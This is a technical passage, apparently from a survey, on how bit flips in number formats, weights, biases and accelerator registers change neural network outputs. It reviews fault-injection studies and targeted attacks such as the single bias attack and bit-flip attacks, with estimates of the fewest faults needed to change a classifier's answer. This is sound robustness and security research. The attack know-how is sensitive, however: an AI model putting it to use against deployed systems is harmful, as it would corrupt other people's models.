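The stored exponent of 1.0 in FP32 is 127, or 01111111 in binary. Flipping its top bit makes all eight bits 1, a pattern reserved for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). The result is infinity if the mantissa is zero, as it is for 1.0, and NaN otherwise, as for 1.5. Every number from 1 up to but not including 2 has this exponent. The same flip also produces infinity or NaN in BF16, FP16 and E5M2. E4M3 has no infinity and reserves only one pattern per sign for NaN, so 1.0 becomes 256.

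An infinite deviation doesn't always produce the largest possible change in the answer. If it enters one class's sum in the last layer and the hardware compares the raw scores, the output is that class. But many programs first convert the scores into probabilities with a calculation that subtracts the largest score from all of them, which turns the infinite score into NaN because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

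An infinite activation in a hidden layer makes the next layer's sums infinite, either positive or negative depending on the weights. A later layer then adds positive and negative infinities and gets NaN, which soon spreads to every class score. Any comparison with NaN is false, so the reported class depends on how the program searches for the maximum, and it may be the same for every image. A simple check for NaN would reveal the fault, but without one the program returns the wrong answer with no warning.

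Very large finite values can lead to the same result. A value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ overflows to infinity if a later FP32 layer more than doubles it, as does 32,768 in FP16. A deviation somewhat above the margin therefore reaches a chosen class more reliably than the largest deviation the format allows.

### Why flips from 0 to 1 do more harm

Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1, counting from 0 at the least significant bit, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j). The factors are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 for the first five bits, and reach 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the eighth. Flipping a bit from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor, so the number moves towards zero and changes by less than its own size. In FP32, for example, the top exponent bit of 3.0 is 1, and flipping it leaves a value close to zero, a change of about −3. Li and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between the two flip directions in their random fault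 injections.

Flipping the top exponent bit of an exact zero from 0 to 1 gives 2 in every format in the table. This matters because ReLU produces so many zeros.

The effect of flipping a particular bit therefore depends on the original value. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for fault injection, includes an experiment on an activation layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier. The experiment made 65,536 injections each for bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, and bit 27, a lower exponent bit whose flip multiplies or divides the value by 65,536. Flipping the same bit had little or no effect on accuracy for some ranges of activations but caused a large drop for others. For activations between about 0.00003 and 2, bit 30 is 0 and bit 27 is 1, so only flipping bit 30 enlarges the value. From 2 up to 131,072, only flipping bit 27 does.

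The top exponent bit is 0 in most trained weights. Hassan and Rehman (2026) found in *UniCASE* that the weights of three image classifiers were concentrated around zero and that their highest exponent bits hardly varied. When they compared the same weights in several formats, the four lowest exponent bits and the five highest mantissa bits were almost always identical in FP16 and BF16, so flipping one of those bits has the same effect in both. Flipping FP16's one remaining exponent bit changes a weight by a factor of 65,536, while flipping one of BF16's remaining four can change it by a factor of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸.

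Hassan and Rehman designed a 16-bit format that makes room for error-correcting bits by replacing the highest exponent bits with a single indicator bit. The indicator bit is 0 for weights with a magnitude below 2 and 1 for larger ones, and flipping it changes the weight by a factor of 65,536. When they injected faults at each bit position, the largest accuracy losses, up to 80%, came from faults in the sign bit, the indicator bit and the two exponent bits that change a weight by factors of 256 and 16. Faults in the other two exponent bits and the top two mantissa bits caused moderate losses, and faults in the next three mantissa bits caused almost none.

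These measurements come from the compressed format, which has no counterpart to BF16's three highest exponent bits, so they are a better guide to FP16 than to BF16. They also place the sign bit in the top group, whereas *Unicorn-CIM* found sign errors to be milder. A sign flip can have a large effect when the weight is large, and any ranking by accuracy depends on which weights the faults hit.

### INT8 products, accumulators and activations

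INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, and a separate scale gives the size of one step. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes the usual INT8 network, which uses 8 bits for weights and activations and 32 bits for biases and accumulators, then converts back to 8 bits at the end of each layer.

Suppose a weight step is 0.01 and an activation step is 0.05, so one step of their product is 0.0005. The product of two INT8 numbers lies between −128 × 127 = −16,256 steps and (−128) × (−128) = 16,384 steps. A product that should be near zero can gain at most 16,384 × 0.0005, or about 8.2. Overcoming a margin of 20 therefore takes at least three such wrong products. A product that should be at the bottom of the range can gain up to 16.3, so two such products are enough.

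This calculation assumes that the fault changes the multiplier's inputs. A fault in its output can produce values that no pair of INT8 inputs could. A 16-bit product register can hold up to 32,767 steps, or 16.4, so corrupting two products whose correct values are near zero can close a margin of 20.

Most hardware stores signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit of an 8-bit number counts as −128 and the other bits have positive values. Flipping the top bit of 1 gives −127. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) points out that a sign-bit flip turns a very small number into a very large one of the opposite sign. The flip changes an 8-bit weight by 128 steps, or 1.28 at a step size of 0.01. If each affected weight multiplies an activation of 1.0, closing a margin of 20 takes 16 such flips. The same paper describes 32-bit biases,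 which a sign-bit flip changes by 2³¹ steps.

The accumulator has the same range. Flipping its second-highest bit moves the sum by 2³⁰ steps, or about 537,000 on the scale of the class scores. A margin of 20 is 40,000 steps, and flipping bit 16 moves the sum by more than that, 65,536 steps. If the runner-up's sum is positive but below 65,536 steps, bits 16 to 30 are all 0, and flipping any one of them makes the runner-up win. In a small negative sum, those bits are all 1 and flipping one makes the sum more negative, so only the sign bit can raise it by enough. Unlike in floating point, flipping a given bit of an integer moves the value by the same amount whether the bit goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

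| Where the fault is | Largest change to the gap between two scores | Fewest faults for a margin of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of a last-layer weight, with activation 1.0 | 1.28 | 16 |
| Inputs to a multiplier, product near zero | 8.2 | 3 |
| 16-bit product register, product near zero | 16.4 | 2 |
| One activation entering the last layer | 16.2 | 2 |
| One bit of a last-layer accumulator | about 1.07 million | 1 |

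The activation limit comes from requantisation, the conversion back to 8 bits. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator that shifts the 32-bit sum to the right, rounds it and clips anything outside the 8-bit range. Rounding can mask small errors, and clipping reduces large ones.

With an activation step of 0.05, a hidden layer's INT8 output is at most 127 steps, or 6.35, even after an accumulator error of 537,000. Two INT8 weights differ by at most 255 steps, or 2.55, so this activation can change the gap between two scores by at most 6.35 × 2.55, or 16.2. In a fully connected network, one flipped accumulator bit in the layer before the last therefore cannot close a margin of 20, but the same flip in the last layer can. Earlier layers have no such simple limit, because the wrong activation affects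 many neurons before it reaches the scores.

Clipping the final scores to 8 bits would help little, because the runner-up's corrupted score would still be at the top of the range, above every score not already there.

Jonckers and colleagues tested all of these places in a simulation of their accelerator, flipping one random bit in one register at a random moment in each test. Faults in 8-bit registers rarely changed the class. In the 32-bit accumulator, the share of flips that changed the class reached about 25% for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, 2.5% for LeNet (a small convolutional network) on the same digits, and 30% for LeNet on colour photographs. They attribute this sensitivity to the accumulator's wide range and the long time it holds a running sum. They suspect that the photograph network had smaller margins, since its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 98.6%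 for the digits.

Large language models use the same arithmetic. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, studied Nvidia's H100 chip, which adds INT8 products in 32-bit accumulators that have no error-detecting code. In a medical language model, flipping one high accumulator bit changed the generated text for 85% of the questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. The changed answers may still be correct, but the result is evidence against a general claim that INT8 is robust. That claim is reasonable for stored weights and single products but fails for accumulators and biases.

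### Expected errors for integer and floating-point weights

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the average damage from random flips in stored weights. They assume that every bit flips independently with probability p, and compare the corrupted sum y′ of a neuron with the correct sum y. For B-bit integer weights w_i and activations x_i, the expected squared error is:

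E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σx_i² + p² × (Σx_i(1 + 2w_i))²

When flips are rare, the first term dominates. It comes from the sum of the squared bit values, 1, 4, 16 and so on up to the sign bit, which equals (4^B − 1)/3. Measured in squared steps, this sum is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights. If both formats cover the same range of weights, a 4-bit step is 16 times as large, so its square is 256 times as large. In squared INT8 steps, the INT4 sum is therefore 85 × 256 = 21,760, almost the same as for INT8. The sign bit covers half the range in both formats and accounts for most of the error.

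The floating-point theorem has the same structure, but uses the mean and mean square of each corrupted weight instead of fixed bit values. Bacellar and colleagues show that the mantissa's contribution stays bounded, while in the worst case the mean square grows like 2^(2^E) with the number of exponent bits E. For an FP32 weight of 0.5 and a flip probability of one in a million, a flip of the top exponent bit contributes (1.7 × 10³⁸)² × 10⁻⁶ to the mean square. The root-mean-square error is therefore about 1.7 × 10³⁵, even though the weight is almost always unchanged. The theorem excludes infinities and NaNs, so it doesn't cover a flip of the top exponent bit of 1.0, which produces infinity.

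Averages can hide the worst case for integers too. In an INT8 neuron with 100 activations of 1.0, a weight step of 0.01 and the same flip probability, the root-mean-square error is about 0.015, but a single sign-bit flip in a weight changes the sum by 1.28. The smallest harmful corruption depends on this worst-case change, not on the average error.

Many quantised networks also use one scale and one zero-point (the integer that represents a weight of zero) for a whole layer. Bacellar and colleagues note that a bit flip in either one changes every weight in the layer. Random flips rarely hit these shared numbers, which make up only 0.05% of the bits in a layer with 10,000 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale. But an adversary can target them, and an FP32 scale has the same vulnerable exponent as any other FP32 number.

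In their experiments on small networks, FP32 and FP16 models fell to random guessing at a flip probability of around 10⁻⁵, while networks with 1-bit weights remained usable up to about 10⁻³. The basic test network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, which gives about 203,000 weights for 784-pixel images of digits. At a flip probability of 10⁻⁵, an FP32 model of this size has roughly 65 flipped bits, about two of them top exponent bits. An INT8 model has a quarter as many bits, so it gets only about 16 flips. Some of the difference between formats therefore comes from the number of flipped bits.

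### An electromagnetic pulse on four weight formats

Breier and colleagues tested physical faults instead of simulated ones. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and converted their weights to FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4. They loaded the weights into a memory chip 4 MB at a time and hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse per chunk. Then they put each damaged chunk back into an otherwise intact model and measured that model's accuracy on 4,096 images, using an undisturbed graphics card. This produced 352 damaged models.

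| Model | Accuracy before | Damage near the front | Damage in the middle | Damage near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |

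The floating-point ResNets dropped to about 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing, wherever the corruption was. Networks with integer weights stayed much more accurate when the corruption was in later layers, but integer weights gave no useful protection in layers near the input.

Each pulse flipped on average between 6.0% and 7.5% of the bits in a chunk, depending on the format. That is at least 2 million bits, so a pulse should not be counted as a single fault. The experiment therefore compares how well the formats tolerate massive damage, and gives only a very loose upper bound on the number of wrong weights needed to change an answer.

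The pulse turned about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a chunk (roughly 13,000) and about 0.1% of the FP16 weights into NaN. A single NaN weight makes its neuron's sum NaN even if the activation it multiplies is zero, so the collapse is unsurprising. In one chunk of ResNet-18, the FP32 weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and reached ±3 × 10³⁸ afterwards.

The size of the layers also affected the results. The middle of VGG-11 is a fully connected layer with about 100 million weights, and Breier and colleagues estimate that one pulse changed only 0.6% of them in INT8. But size alone cannot explain the difference between the formats, because an FP32 chunk holds only a quarter as many of that layer's weights as an INT8 chunk, and damaging it still destroyed the model's accuracy.

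The particular faults probably made the integer formats look more resilient than they are. The pulse often overwrote bytes with 254 or 255, which represent −2 and −1 in two's complement, the encoding that Breier and colleagues describe as usual for these formats. These values are close to zero. Breier and colleagues, however, explain INT8's resilience by saying that such a byte sets the weight to its maximum. In FP32, four consecutive bytes of 254 form a weight of about −1.7 × 10³⁸. Setting the same INT8 weights to −128 or 127 could do considerably more damage, although each weight would still stay within its range.

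### FP8 and formats with a shared scale

Few measurements exist for FP8. Bacellar and colleagues plot its accuracy for bit-flip probabilities from 1% to 40%, and it matches that of FP32 and FP16 throughout. But even at 1%, about one in thirteen FP8 weights contains a wrong bit, and networks in all three formats are no more accurate than random guessing, so the plots don't show how a single fault affects FP8.

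The newest 4-bit formats add a shared scale for each small block of numbers. *CertiSum* (2026) describes MXFP4 as using blocks of 32 numbers, each block with a scale that is an 8-bit power of two. Each number is stored as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses the same 4-bit numbers in blocks of 16, with a scale in FP8 E4M3, according to *Golden Ruler* (2026).

An error in one of these 4-bit numbers changes its value by at most 12 times the scale, which happens when a sign flip turns −6 into 6 or the reverse. If the scale is 0.125, that is a change of 1.5. But flipping the top bit of that scale multiplies all 32 numbers in an MXFP4 block by 2¹²⁸, or all 16 in an NVFP4 block by 256. If a block lies along the inputs of one neuron, a wrong weight scale corrupts up to 32 products in the same sum. If the hardware instead applies the scale once to the sum of the whole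 block, the fault produces a single wrong addend.

Random faults hit block scales far more often than a scale shared by a whole layer. The scale takes up 8 of the 136 bits in an MXFP4 block (5.9%) and 8 of the 72 bits in an NVFP4 block (11%).

As of October 2026, no published work appears to measure how a single bit flip in MXFP4 or NVFP4 changes a classifier's answer. The closest evidence concerns block floating point, a related family of formats in which the numbers in a block share an exponent but keep separate mantissas. In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the registers of an accelerator that uses block floating point. In memories and buffers, exponent faults caused most of the damage, and mantissa faults rarely made the network fail. In the arithmetic units, faults in the shared exponent caused much larger deviations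 than exponent faults in ordinary floating point, because they rescaled the whole block.

High mantissa bits were also sensitive. To give all numbers in a block the same exponent, the hardware shifts the smaller ones to the right, which leaves zeros at the front of the intermediate results. In an example from Zhang, Guan and colleagues, a result has ten leading zeros, and flipping the first raises the exponent of the final value by ten, which can make the value about a thousand times larger. An INT8 accumulator has the same weakness, because flips in its unused high bits can change the sum the most.

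## What random fault injection shows about bits and layers

A flipped exponent bit can make a value enormous, but ReLU or pooling may still remove the error before it reaches the class scores. Researchers measure how often such errors change the output by running a network many times, flipping one random bit in each run, and counting the changed answers. This method, called fault injection, shows which bits and layers are sensitive to errors.

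### How to read a fault-injection rate

For each run, the software picks a random register, weight or activation and a bit within it to flip. If the simulation follows the hardware's clock, the software also picks when the flip happens. The fault counts as harmful if the network's answer differs from that of a clean run. Most studies flip only one bit per run, which is realistic for radiation. In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) put the chance of two flips in the same clock cycle at about 10⁻³² for an accelerator with 4,648 flip-flops in geostationary orbit.

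If the answer changes in x of n runs, the estimated rate is p = x/n, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 150 changed answers in 3,000 runs, the rate is 5% and the interval runs from 4.2% to 5.8%. If no answer changes, this formula gives an interval of zero width, so a common rule of thumb is to use 3/n as the upper limit, which is 0.1% for 3,000 runs.

*TreeFI* counts 9,437,184 possible single-bit flips in the activations of ResNet8. If even 0.1% of them changed the answer, more than 9,400 flips would be harmful. If only one did, 3,000 random injections would have about a 0.03% chance of hitting it, but someone who could choose the fault could use it to change the answer.

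A changed answer, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the minimum number of errors needed. In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues list the rates at which injected errors changed the answers of nine image classifiers, ranging from 0.1% to 1.6%. For eight of them, including ResNet-50, at least one study injected the error into a neuron's output, so one wrong activation changed the answer for at least some inputs. The studies used different number formats and fault models, so the rates can't be used to rank the networks.

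### Bit flips in four image classifiers

Much of this research builds on a simulation of an accelerator's latches, the small storage elements between its multipliers and adders. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) injected 3,000 faults per latch, one per run. The hardware reads these latches only once before overwriting them, so each fault corrupted one product or one running sum. The study left out faults in control logic and main memory.

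AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN sort photographs into a thousand classes, while the much smaller ConvNet sorts them into ten. AlexNet and CaffeNet differ only slightly, and both have five convolutional and three fully connected layers. NiN has twelve convolutional layers and no fully connected ones, and ConvNet has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Li and colleagues tested each network in three floating-point formats (64, 32 and 16 bits) and three fixed-point formats. A fixed-point number is an integer with a binary point at a set position. In this study, any result outside a fixed-point format's range became the largest or smallest value the format can hold.

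In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the top class when the network used a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits. In FP32, the share was 0.38%. In another 32-bit fixed-point format, with 5 integer bits and 26 fraction bits, the share was about 0.03%, 240 times lower than in the first format.

The two fixed-point formats differ in vulnerability because their binary points are in different positions. In CaffeNet, flipping the 30th bit changed the answer in 26.65% of runs with 21 integer bits but in only 0.22% with 5. That bit represents a value 65,536 times as large in the format with 21 integer bits. If bits are numbered from zero, flipping it changes the stored number by about a million in that format and by 16 in the other. In both fixed-point formats, only the integer bits were vulnerable. In floating point, nearly all the harm came from the high exponent bits.

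Li and colleagues attribute a format's vulnerability to the range of values it can represent. This fits the two fixed-point formats but not FP32, which has a far larger range than either and a rate 19 times lower than the wide fixed-point format. The number of dangerous bits probably matters too. In the wide fixed-point format, 14 of the 32 bits are worth 128 or more, so almost half of all flips change the value by at least 128. In FP32, a typical value close to zero changes that much only if the top exponent bit flips.

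The narrow format has a low rate, but it can only hold values between about −32 and 32. AlexNet's first layer produced activations from −692 to 663 without any fault, so the format would clip many correct values. The rate only compares faulty runs with clean ones, so it is no evidence that the network remains accurate in that format.

When a fault changed the answer of a network with a thousand classes, the new answer was usually outside the original top five, whereas with ten classes it was usually still among them. These results don't show how often a fault produces one particular class, so the experiments give upper bounds only for untargeted changes.

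Li and colleagues also flipped bits in the memories of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, with a 16-bit fixed-point format that covers values from −32 to 32. They injected 3,000 faults into each kind of memory for each network:

| Place of the flipped bit | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 69.70% | 0.16% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Weight memory | 66.37% | 3.17% | 2.87% | 4.13% |
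| Activation register | 70.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Partial-sum register | 27.98% | 0.06% | 0.17% | 0.00% |

In the three larger networks, faults in stored weights caused the most errors, because the hardware reuses each stored weight in many products. A wrong partial sum affects only the next addition, yet such faults changed ConvNet's answer in 28% of runs. For NiN, 3,000 faults in the partial-sum register changed no answers, so the true rate is probably below 0.1%, though it may not be zero.

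Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's fragility to its few layers, lack of normalisation and small number of classes. Its small activations are probably another reason. In its first layer they stay between −1.5 and 1.4, so a flip can produce a value, such as 32, that is more than twenty times larger than any normal one. A value of 32 is within the usual range in AlexNet's first layer.

### Why the size of an error matters more than the number of wrong activations

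In AlexNet with FP16, Li and colleagues found that pooling or ReLU masked an average of 84.36% of faults before they reached the last layer. Their separate figures for the five convolutional layers imply a share closer to 92%, so the exact number is uncertain.

Errors from the first layer were the most likely to reach the end of the network: 19.4% did, compared with 1.6% from the fifth layer. An early error also has more layers in which to spread to other activations. But first-layer faults rarely changed AlexNet's answer, and on average only 5.5% of the faults that reached the last layer affected the final ranking of the classes. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the errors matters more than the number of wrong activations.

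Of the corrupted activations that led to a wrong answer, 80% were outside the range their layer produces without faults, compared with 9.67% of those that did no harm. Because harmless faults were much more common, these figures don't mean that an out-of-range value usually changes the answer. According to the 2025 retrospective, only 0.32% of faults changed AlexNet's answer in FP16.

In *FIdelity* (2020), He, Balaprakash and Li measured how the size of an error affects a network's answer. They took FP16 versions of three image classifiers and selected the faults that made exactly one neuron's output wrong. Fewer than 4% of these faults changed the answer when the deviation was at most 100, compared with more than 45% when it was larger. One wrong activation was therefore often enough to change the answer, though many deviations above 100 did not and some smaller ones did.

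The number of wrong activations does matter when it is very large. When about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong, He and colleagues found that the final answer was correct only about 15% of the time.

### How many values one flipped register bit can corrupt

The *FIdelity* results come from 46 million injections into a software model of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia. He and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the 2017 study by Li and colleagues, for assuming that a flipped register bit changes only one value that the software can see. In the NVDLA configuration they studied, the number of wrong neuron outputs depends on what the register holds:

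| What the register holds | Share of flip-flops | Wrong neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation or weight on its way to on-chip memory | 7.3% | all that use the value |
| Activation on its way to or inside the multipliers | 16.2% | 16 |
| Weight on its way to or inside the multipliers | 21.6% | up to 16 |
| Partial sum or finished output | 37.9% | 1 |
| Control signal for one calculation | 5.7% | 1 |
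| Control setting for the whole layer | 11.3% | a large number, or all |

NVDLA sends each activation to 16 multipliers at once, so one flipped bit in an activation register produces up to 16 wrong products, each in a different neuron's sum. NVDLA also holds each weight in place for up to 16 cycles, so a flipped bit in a weight can affect up to 16 neurons, all in the same output channel.

To validate this model, He and colleagues compared it with 60,000 injections into a detailed simulation of the chip's registers. About 50,000 of these had no effect on the layer's output. In all 8,262 cases where a datapath fault changed the output, the software model produced the same wrong values in the same neurons. They also tried the simpler method of flipping one bit in one software value, which underestimated the accelerator's failure rate by a factor of up to 25.

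*FIdelity* is clearly the better method for estimating how often a chip fails, but the simpler method gives clearer evidence about the minimum number of corrupted values needed to change the output. A wrong answer after 16 neurons were corrupted doesn't show that corrupting one would have been enough.

FP16 networks failed more often than integer ones in most tests. He and colleagues suggest that FP16's larger range allows larger errors. INT8 networks generally failed more often than INT16 networks, perhaps because the loss of precision makes an error of the same size more harmful.

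The December 2025 study by Jonckers and colleagues, which found that accumulators were the most vulnerable part of an INT8 accelerator, also recorded errors that altered the class scores without changing the class. These were only slightly less common for LeNet than for the three-layer network on the same handwritten digits, so LeNet removed few of the errors. But LeNet's class changed only about a tenth as often, which Jonckers and colleagues attribute to greater redundancy in the network.

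In LeNet's pooling registers, almost 18% of flips altered the scores with the smallest multiplier array, but hardly any changed the class. These registers hold their values for a long time, which leaves more time for a fault to occur, but each has only 8 bits, which limits the size of the error. Treating every change in the scores as harmful would therefore greatly overstate the number of harmful faults.

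Their 2024 study measured in more detail how large the errors were as they left the accelerator. Its 10 million runs used artificial data instead of a trained network, so it doesn't show whether the errors would have changed an answer. Flips in the 8-bit registers before the accumulator caused mostly small errors, because the hardware shifts the finished sum to the right before storing it. Flips in the 32-bit registers caused much larger ones. In larger arrays, faults in the activation registers were more likely to reach the output, because each activation passes through more columns, which raises the chance that at least one affected sum is positive and survives ReLU.

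### Why some layers are more fragile than others

In the 2017 study by Li and colleagues, faults in fully connected layers were more likely to change the network's answer than faults in convolutional layers. The fully connected layers come last in the network, so they affect the ranking of the classes more directly. A wrong activation that feeds into a fully connected layer also enters every sum in that layer, whereas one that feeds into a convolutional layer at first affects only nearby positions.

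Later layers also tend to have smaller values. AlexNet's class scores ranged from −5.5 to 15.8 without faults, so no margin in those runs could exceed about 21. FP16 can represent numbers up to 65,504, and there is no later layer to reduce an error in a score.

AlexNet and CaffeNet were unusually resistant to faults in their first two layers because of local response normalisation. This operation divides each activation by a number that grows with that activation and those at the same position in neighbouring channels, so a huge wrong value is divided by a large number. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer in a 64-bit floating-point format and measured the Euclidean distance between the faulty and correct activations after each layer. The distance fell sharply between the first and second layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, but stayed roughly the same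 through NiN and ConvNet, which don't use this normalisation. Within each of those two networks, all the convolutional layers were also about equally fragile.

*TreeFI* found that the three earliest layers of ResNet8 were among the most failure-prone, so early layers are not always safer. A likely reason is that ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which scales an error by a fixed factor however large it is. The experiments also differ in that *TreeFI* flipped bits in FP32 activations, while Li and colleagues flipped bits in latches.

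Layers also differ in sensitivity in newer architectures, at least under a different kind of disturbance, small random noise. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added this noise to one layer at a time. In the language model Falcon-7B, noise in the least sensitive layer multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.05, and noise in the most sensitive layer multiplied it by about 190. For Llama-3 8B, the factors were 12.5 and about 174,500.

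The differences were smaller among classifiers. BERT, a language model used here to classify sentences as positive or negative, lost between 0.3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the layer. For the vision transformer ViT-L/16, Mubarik and colleagues measured the change in the direction of the class scores on a scale from 0 to 200. The change stayed below 0.05 for every layer, so no layer was sensitive in any practical sense at this noise level. Because the noise affects a whole layer rather than a single value, these tests don't show how many corrupted values it takes to change an output, and the layers most sensitive to noise may not be the ones most sensitive to a bit flip.

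### Why the original value matters as well as the bit

Rates for a particular bit or layer still average over very different cases. As the earlier example from ResNet8 showed, flipping one exponent bit can enlarge some activations enormously and shrink others towards zero. *TreeFI* takes this into account by dividing the activations of each layer into intervals within which flipping a given bit has a similar effect. It estimates the rate for each interval separately and then combines them:

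p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

W₁ is the share of activations in the first interval, p₁ is the share of flips in that interval that change the answer, and so on for the other intervals. Suppose 1% of a layer's activations are in an interval where half the flips change the answer, and flips in the other 99% never do. Random flips would then change the answer 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of the time. Someone who could choose which activation to corrupt could pick one in that interval and change the answer half the time.

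This division also greatly reduces the number of injections needed. For ResNet8, trying every possible activation flip takes 9.4 million injections per input set, and an earlier statistical method needed 740,354. *TreeFI* needed 34,934 and finished in 28 minutes instead of more than seven hours. Its average errors, compared with the exhaustive test, stayed within the target of one percentage point. That margin is fine for comparing bits and layers, but it is larger than AlexNet's overall FP32 failure rate of 0.38%, so many flips could still be harmful even when the estimated rate is zero.

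The savings come from a rule that works well for estimating rates but poorly for finding the worst fault. *TreeFI* gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how much the flip changes the value compared with the layer's normal range, and assigns injections to the intervals in proportion to W√(r(1 − r)). The square root is largest at r = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and falls to zero at r = 0 and r = 1. An interval with a risk score of 0.99 gets about a fifth as many injections as an equally common one with a score of 0.5, even though intervals with scores close to 1 are the best place to start looking for the smallest harmful corruption.

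## The fewest changed parameters: biases, weights and single bits

Random injection seldom hits the most harmful fault, so some researchers calculate which fault to cause. In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), Liu, Wei and colleagues proposed two ways to do this for a network's parameters: the single bias attack and the gradient descent attack mentioned earlier.

### Changing one bias

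An output bias is the easiest parameter to analyse, because the last layer adds it directly to one class score. Suppose the scores are 12 for class A, 9 for B and −3 for C. Raising C's bias by more than 15 makes C the answer. In the fault-free AlexNet runs described earlier, no two scores could differ by more than about 21, so adding 22 to the bias of any class would have made that class the answer for every image.

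A hidden bias affects the scores only through its neuron's activation. Suppose C's weight for a neuron in the last hidden layer is 0.2 higher than A's. For C to overcome A's lead of 15, the activation has to rise by more than 75. ReLU passes on any positive sum unchanged, so a large enough bias can produce this rise. If the neuron's sum starts at −30, the bias has to rise by more than 105, because the first 30 only bring the sum up to zero. A sigmoid activation never exceeds 1, so it could move the gap by at most 0.2, however large the bias. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of reverse engineering networks with faults, therefore limits the hidden-layer version of the attack to ReLU and similar functions. Even with ReLU, C may not win, because B can overtake it if B's weight for that neuron is larger.

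According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), Liu and colleagues observed that some parameters control the outputs linearly. In a ReLU network, a hidden bias does this as long as changing it doesn't switch any neuron on or off or alter which activation a max-pooling block selects. The change then reaches the scores only through multiplication by fixed weights and addition.

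One objection is that the attack needs an implausible bias. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that changing a hidden bias requires altering its value severely, and that Liu and colleagues tested their attacks only in simulation. If trained biases lie between −1 and 1, a bias of 106 stands out. Physical faults also usually cannot set a bias to an arbitrary value. In FP32, one flipped bit can raise a bias of 0.1 to 1.6 or to 3.4 × 10³⁷, but to nothing in between. A single flip to the larger value can still make an output class win, although a simple range check would catch it.

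A bit flip can more easily produce a large bias in an INT8 network, because these networks usually store biases as 32-bit integers on the accumulator's scale. With the product step of 0.0005 used earlier, flipping bit 16 of an output bias from 0 to 1 adds about 33 to the class score. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in six convolutional classifiers and recorded the squared change in the class scores. The average squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a typical group of 32-bit biases as for a typical group of 8-bit parameters. The square root of that ratio implies that the scores moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far.

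In ResNet-18, flipping one random bit in the 32-bit parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit parameters caused no loss. Random flips rarely hit the 32-bit biases because 8-bit parameters hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks.

Most of these biases belong to convolutional layers, where one bias is added to every sum in a channel. Conversion to 8 bits caps each activation, but flipping a high bit of the bias pushes the whole channel to that cap. One wrong parameter can then produce thousands of wrong activations, so these measurements are little help in finding the smallest number of wrong products that can change the output.

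### The gradient descent attack

Raising an output bias favours one class on every later input. The gradient descent attack spreads the change over many parameters to avoid this. The gradient measures how much a small change in each parameter would raise the probability of the chosen class. *SNIFF* compares the attack to a well-known method for altering images, but the attack changes the network's parameters instead of the pixels.

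The first solution usually changes far too many parameters. Liu and colleagues therefore set the smallest change to zero, checked that the attack still worked, and repeated. This finds a smaller set, but because it starts from a solution that spreads the change across many parameters, it can easily miss one that changes only a single parameter.

The counts vary widely. For a typical ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Dumont and colleagues say the attack needs hundreds of faults. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, tried it on an 8-bit ResNet with the same collection and needed about 27 flipped bits per image. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the settings differed, and each is only an upper bound on the fewest changes needed for the network tested.

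### The fault sneaking attack

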